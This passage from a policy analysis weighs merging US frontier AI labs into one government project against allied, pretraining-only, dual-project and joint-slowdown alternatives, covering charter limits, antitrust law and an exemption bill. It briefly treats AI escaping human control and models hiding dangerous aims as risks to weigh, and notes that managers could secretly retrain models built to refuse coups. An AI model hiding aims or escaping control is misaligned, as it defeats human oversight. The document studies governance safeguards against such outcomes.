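
Supporters of a public monopoly can reply that a law could limit its powers and require it to serve everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives this reply some support, arguing that if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, a government-led project is better than a private one. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and after building AGI, a chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it.

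But the note also describes a protection that applies only to private companies, whose government starts out far stronger than they are, can monitor them and can take them over by force. Nobody inside the United States could do that to a project the government itself ran. The note therefore favours a coalition of democracies, formed under an agreement that expires after a fixed number of years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. A purely American merger would have no other members, though Congress could give it an expiry date.

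Governments sometimes obey limits that nobody could force on them. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, and he returned them the same day. The Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling, but Truman needed the cooperation of officials, legislators and voters who expected him to obey it. A president whose ministries and army ran on loyal AI would need less of that cooperation.

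The limits that Congress might write into a charter depend on different things:

| Limit | What makes it work now | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Congress can cut the project's budget | Staff and suppliers stop work if nobody pays them | AI does most of the work, or the project earns its own money |
| Courts can order the project to stop | Officials carry out the orders | Officials obey the president instead, or AI has replaced them |
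| The charter expires after five years | Congress has to vote to renew it | The project manipulates the vote or carries on without one |
| The project's models refuse to help with a coup | The developers' training | Managers retrain the models |

Budgets, courts and expiry dates all depend on people whom AI could replace or manipulate. These checks are strong while the project still needs thousands of staff, and weaken as it needs fewer. Training models to refuse illegal orders becomes more valuable as AI takes over the work, but it offers no protection from anyone who can secretly retrain the models.

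A written limit can still help after the project becomes powerful, because it lets everyone see at the same time that a leader has broken the law. South Korea's constitution let parliament end martial law by a majority vote, so soldiers and officials could tell when President Yoon's orders had lost their legal basis. But a written limit only helps while the government still depends on people who can refuse orders.

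An assessor can test the charter by asking how many people would have to agree before anyone could retrain the models, delete their activity records or run them without safeguards. If five managers are enough, the charter offers little protection. The group should be much larger and include people who answer to neither the project nor the president.

### Weighing a coup against a loss of control

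Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they say this is very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure centralisation would be good.

They also list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft, or regulation of several companies would fail. Someone might design effective limits on a single project. They might also be underestimating the danger that AI escapes human control, which they put below 10%, lower than many others do.

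This last estimate strongly affects the verdict. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control of AI. If the risk of losing control is 10% and the merger cuts it by a third, as in the race models that favour a merger, then the merger is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 7 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the limit rises to about 33 points. Hadshar and Davidson expect a much smaller benefit because they think China would speed up. If the merger cut a 10% risk of losing control by only a tenth, the limit would be 2 points.

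Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many percentage points a merger into a single project would add to the risk that AI is misused to gain power. Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government designs or regulates them. But later government leaders may be less trustworthy than those who approved the merger, and they would find it easier to misuse a project the government already owned than to take control of three separate companies.

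## Comparing a full monopoly with arrangements short of it

A merger is the most drastic way to end the race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government could instead share a project with allies, limit it to one stage of the work, create two projects, or leave the companies separate and let them slow down together. Each option keeps some of the checks that a full merger removes, but usually gives up some control over the pace of development.

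### A project shared with allies

If the United States ran the project with other democracies under the right voting rules, a president could not redirect it alone. In the satellite consortium Intelsat, the American member began in 1964 with 61% of the shares and also managed the system. A later agreement based each member's votes on how much it used the satellites, and capped any member's share of the votes at 40%.

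The United States could build the project by itself, so it would need a reason to accept such a cap. Its allies can offer one, because the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition with firm control of the chip supply could slow Chinese developers, which would let it pause for longer.

Voting rules can also favour caution. If any two members could stop a training run, but restarting it took three-quarters of the votes, a disagreement would leave the project paused.

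Votes give members little control over the project if one of them can take it by force. If every data centre were in Texas, the American government could send in troops and keep the models. The members could encrypt each model and divide the key among their governments, but this protects a model in storage better than one in use, because computers have to decrypt a model to run it. Putting data centres in several countries would give more members a working copy, but it would also give thieves more places to attack.

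The coalition would still be a bloc monopoly, and China might find it as threatening as an American project. If China joined, the project could pause for as long as its members agreed. But the other members would have to let a military rival inspect their most sensitive technology.

### One organisation that only pretrains

In another design, one organisation would control pretraining and test each new model for catastrophic risks. It could do almost nothing else except the further training that these two jobs require, which includes making AI agents for its own research. Six or more companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and test the models for particular uses.

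American companies could no longer race each other at pretraining. The organisation would not sell AI services to the public, so it would be less able to charge monopoly prices or build up profits for lobbying. Engineers who left the organisation could join one of the companies. The companies would also have a reason to examine each model closely, since its flaws would carry over into their own products.

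The boundary would be hard to maintain because developers also improve models after pretraining. The companies could race each other on that work unless the government capped it too. The organisation's research agents might be the most powerful AI in the country, and a rule against selling them would not stop its managers from using them. Every product would share the same base model, so the companies might all miss the same hidden flaw.

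A 1984 court settlement divided the American telephone industry in a similar way. It separated AT&T's local telephone monopolies from its other businesses and barred the local companies from selling long-distance service or making equipment. A federal judge supervised these limits for the next 12 years and ruled on many requests for exceptions. Someone would also have to supervise the limits on a pretraining organisation, and decide harder questions, such as whether it really needs a new research agent for its safety tests.

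### Two projects instead of one

Davidson tentatively preferred two projects. Each can test the other's models, an engineer who objects to what one is doing can move to the other, and a regulator can compare their results. But if the results differ, the regulator can't tell which project is unusual, and two sets of managers can agree on a story more easily than three.

The results from race models are not encouraging. If all Chinese developers count as one racer, having two American projects would cut the number of racers from four to three. The danger then falls from 81% to 75% in Gan's model and from 75% to 67% in the simplest version of the 2013 race model, but rises from 35% to 39% in Polborn's example.

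These figures are based on the assumption that each project chooses its own speed. A government that owned both could set one limit on capability research and reward staff for finding faults in the other project's models rather than for finishing first. The limit might not last, since the government founded its second bomb laboratory partly to speed up the first. Both projects would also answer to the same president. One public project and one private company would protect better against that, and the public project could be the cautious entrant that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend.

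### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also promise to stop competing. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise still stood in March 2026, when *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) treated it as a current commitment. But the Charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify how close to building AGI one must be, which leaves OpenAI to judge both. This condition is especially hard to apply in a tight race. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, it would not be clear that either was about to get there first. Even if OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google would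 still be competing with them.

Carrying out the promise may also be illegal. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it can assist another company only if that company agrees. Felstead points out that a court might see this arrangement as an agreement between competitors to limit the supply of AI.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to produce less.

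In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the law is applied to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models, until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

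- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still limits what the others produce.
- If the companies sign a pause agreement with each other, a court might condemn it per se.

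Inspections, compulsory notices and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows how uncertain a safety defence would be. The Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports leagues can't exist without some agreement among competitors. AI companies would find it harder to claim this exception, since they can make their products without agreeing on anything.

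In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might therefore strike down a pause agreed between AI developers even under the rule of reason, although a judge might treat a danger to millions of third parties differently.

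Losing in court would be expensive, because customers can recover three times their losses. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI). The subscribers say the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They say the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They will have to show that the companies committed to something, which looks difficult because Amodei's essay described a joint slowdown as a step still to come.

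A merger would avoid this problem, since Section 1 does not cover decisions made inside one company. Three companies that agree to slow down may break the law, but if they merged, the combined company could stop whenever it chose. The merger itself would have to comply with the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Congress would probably have to authorise the national project by statute, and it could just as well pass a statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger. Felstead notes that such an order would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

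### The exemption that senators proposed

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would let companies share information and help each other with certain AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks include theft by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these.

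The bill sets several conditions for a joint pause:

- Before it starts, the companies must tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict. They do not need its approval.
- Reducing that risk must be their only purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part".
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a pause that would probably increase the listed risks overall.

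The last condition could defeat the bill's purpose. Since dangerous AI development by China is one of the listed risks, an administration that thought a pause would help China could ask a court to end it. The companies' lawyers might also remain nervous, because customers could still sue and the companies would have to prove their case.

The bill also has gaps in how it protects the public. The notices would be secret, and a pause could last indefinitely. The bill says the exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but this statement covers only the sharing of information and assistance, not pauses. A pause agreement that also fixed prices should fail the test of purpose, but Congress could easily extend the statement to pauses. The bill would not require any company to join a pause.

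Congress has considered the idea more than once. A June amendment in the U.S. House (2026) used much of the same wording, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

### The case for and against an exemption

Supporters say legal uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Employees of leading developers often say privately that this is a central reason the companies don't work together more.

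The companies have asked for different things. Amodei wanted a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, but *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress whether a joint slowdown could be illegal. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

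Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was speaking for himself, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

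The charge that AI companies are trying to keep out competitors fits new regulation better than it fits a pause, because companies that stop training let newcomers catch up. A more plausible worry is that the leaders might prolong a joint slowdown for profit, since it would save them billions of dollars on chips while their customers kept paying the same prices.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a statutory exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. One cited industries' long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter does not bind customers or state governments, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

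Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves room for more joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably right about joint testing and sharing incident reports, but a binding pause is different. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from the per se rule and triple damages, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. The companies could therefore start a joint safety project now, but a binding agreement to stop training probably needs help from Congress.

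### A worked assessment of the merger

All the numbers in this assessment are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic accident, including a loss of control over AI, is 10% if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay separate and 6% if they merge. Suppose also that the chance of someone using AI to seize power is 2% if the companies stay separate and 5% if they merge. If both disasters are equally bad, and we ignore the small chance of both happening, the merger lowers the total risk from 12% to 11%.

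That margin is small, and modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Each row of the table changes one assumption. The totals count a seizure of power as equal to one accident unless the row gives a different weight.

| Assumption | Separate | Merged | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12 | 11 | Merge |
| Merger cuts accident risk only to 7.5% | 12 | 12.5 | Stay separate |
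| Merger raises the risk of a seizure of power to 6.5% | 12 | 12.5 | Stay separate |
| A seizure of power is 1.5 times as bad as an accident | 13 | 13.5 | Stay separate |
| A seizure of power is half as bad as an accident | 11 | 8.5 | Merge |
| Accident risk is 20%, and the merger cuts it to 12% | 22 | 17 | Merge |

The merger removes four percentage points of accident risk and adds three points of political risk. It therefore breaks even when a seizure of power is 4/3, or about 1.33, times as bad as an accident. More generally, it is worthwhile if

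a > w × p

where a is the number of points it takes off the accident risk, p is the number it adds to the risk of a seizure of power, and w is how bad a seizure is compared with an accident.

The comparison so far assumes the merger works as planned. If complacency or a Chinese speed-up kept it from reducing accidents at all, it would still concentrate power, and the total risk would be 15%. The merger would therefore need a 75% chance of success to match the 12% risk of leaving the companies alone.

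Suppose an agreement to slow down would, if it held, reduce accident risk to 7% but slightly raise the risk of a seizure of power, to 2.5%, because executives would get used to acting together. The total risk would be 9.5%. If the agreement collapsed, the risk would return to 12%. The agreement would then be safer than even a merger that is certain to succeed, as long as it had more than a 40% chance of holding.

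That result is fragile too. A company that cheated in secret might gain a dangerous lead over rivals that had stopped, so a collapse could be worse than no agreement. If a collapse raised the total risk to 14%, the agreement would need a 67% chance of holding. An assessor should therefore spend less time refining the risk estimates for the merger and more time finding out whether inspectors could catch cheating.

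### Scoring the arrangements

The scores below are subjective judgements on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The last row assumes that the companies keep their agreement.

| Arrangement | Time to pause | Use of slack | Cross-checks | Staff exit | Regulation | Limits on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, no agreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| One US project | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
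| One project shared with allies | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One organisation that only pretrains | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two US projects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate companies that slow down together | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No arrangement scores above 3 for time to pause, because Chinese developers would keep going in all of them. The single US project would allow a pause of about five months and the joint slowdown about six, so they get the same score. The shared project scores higher than the single US project on using its slack, because members that disagree about speed are less likely to accept one president's deadline. The pretraining organisation scores only 2 for limits on power because of its private research agents.

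Adding up each row would be a mistake because the columns are not equally important. Someone who expects AI to escape human control soon might care only about the first three columns. But the single US project scores no higher in any column than a joint slowdown that holds, so even for that person, the case for the project depends on the slowdown failing.

### Signs that should reverse the judgement

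An assessor who starts out against the merger should reconsider if:

- **Inspectors miss a large secret training run during an agreed pause.** This would suggest that the companies can't verify each other's promises.
- **Courts rule that safety pauses are illegal per se, and Congress neither exempts them nor orders them.** The companies would then have no lawful way to bind each other.
- **One company pulls far ahead of the rest.** Power would become concentrated anyway, so the merger would add less to that danger.
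- **Independent evaluators find that leading models hide dangerous aims, and nobody can correct them.** A higher accident risk makes the same proportional cut more valuable.

An assessor who supports the merger should change sides if:

- **The law lets xAI or Meta keep training frontier models.** The domestic race would continue.
- **China merges its own developers or closes most of the gap.** The project would lose the time that justified it.
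- **The president can dismiss the head of safety, or a few managers can retrain the models without outside approval.** The risk of a seizure of power would then be higher than the plan assumes.
- **The project's first budget puts the pooled chips into faster training.** Its managers would be spending the lead before they had used any of it for safety.

Several of these signs might appear only after the merger, when it would be hard to undo. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and did not vote to break it up until 1974. A merger law could keep the three companies' teams, models and data centres separable for the first two years, and require the companies to split again unless Congress voted to keep them merged. That would lose some of the benefit of pooling, but it would give the government a practical way to undo the merger if the signs appeared.
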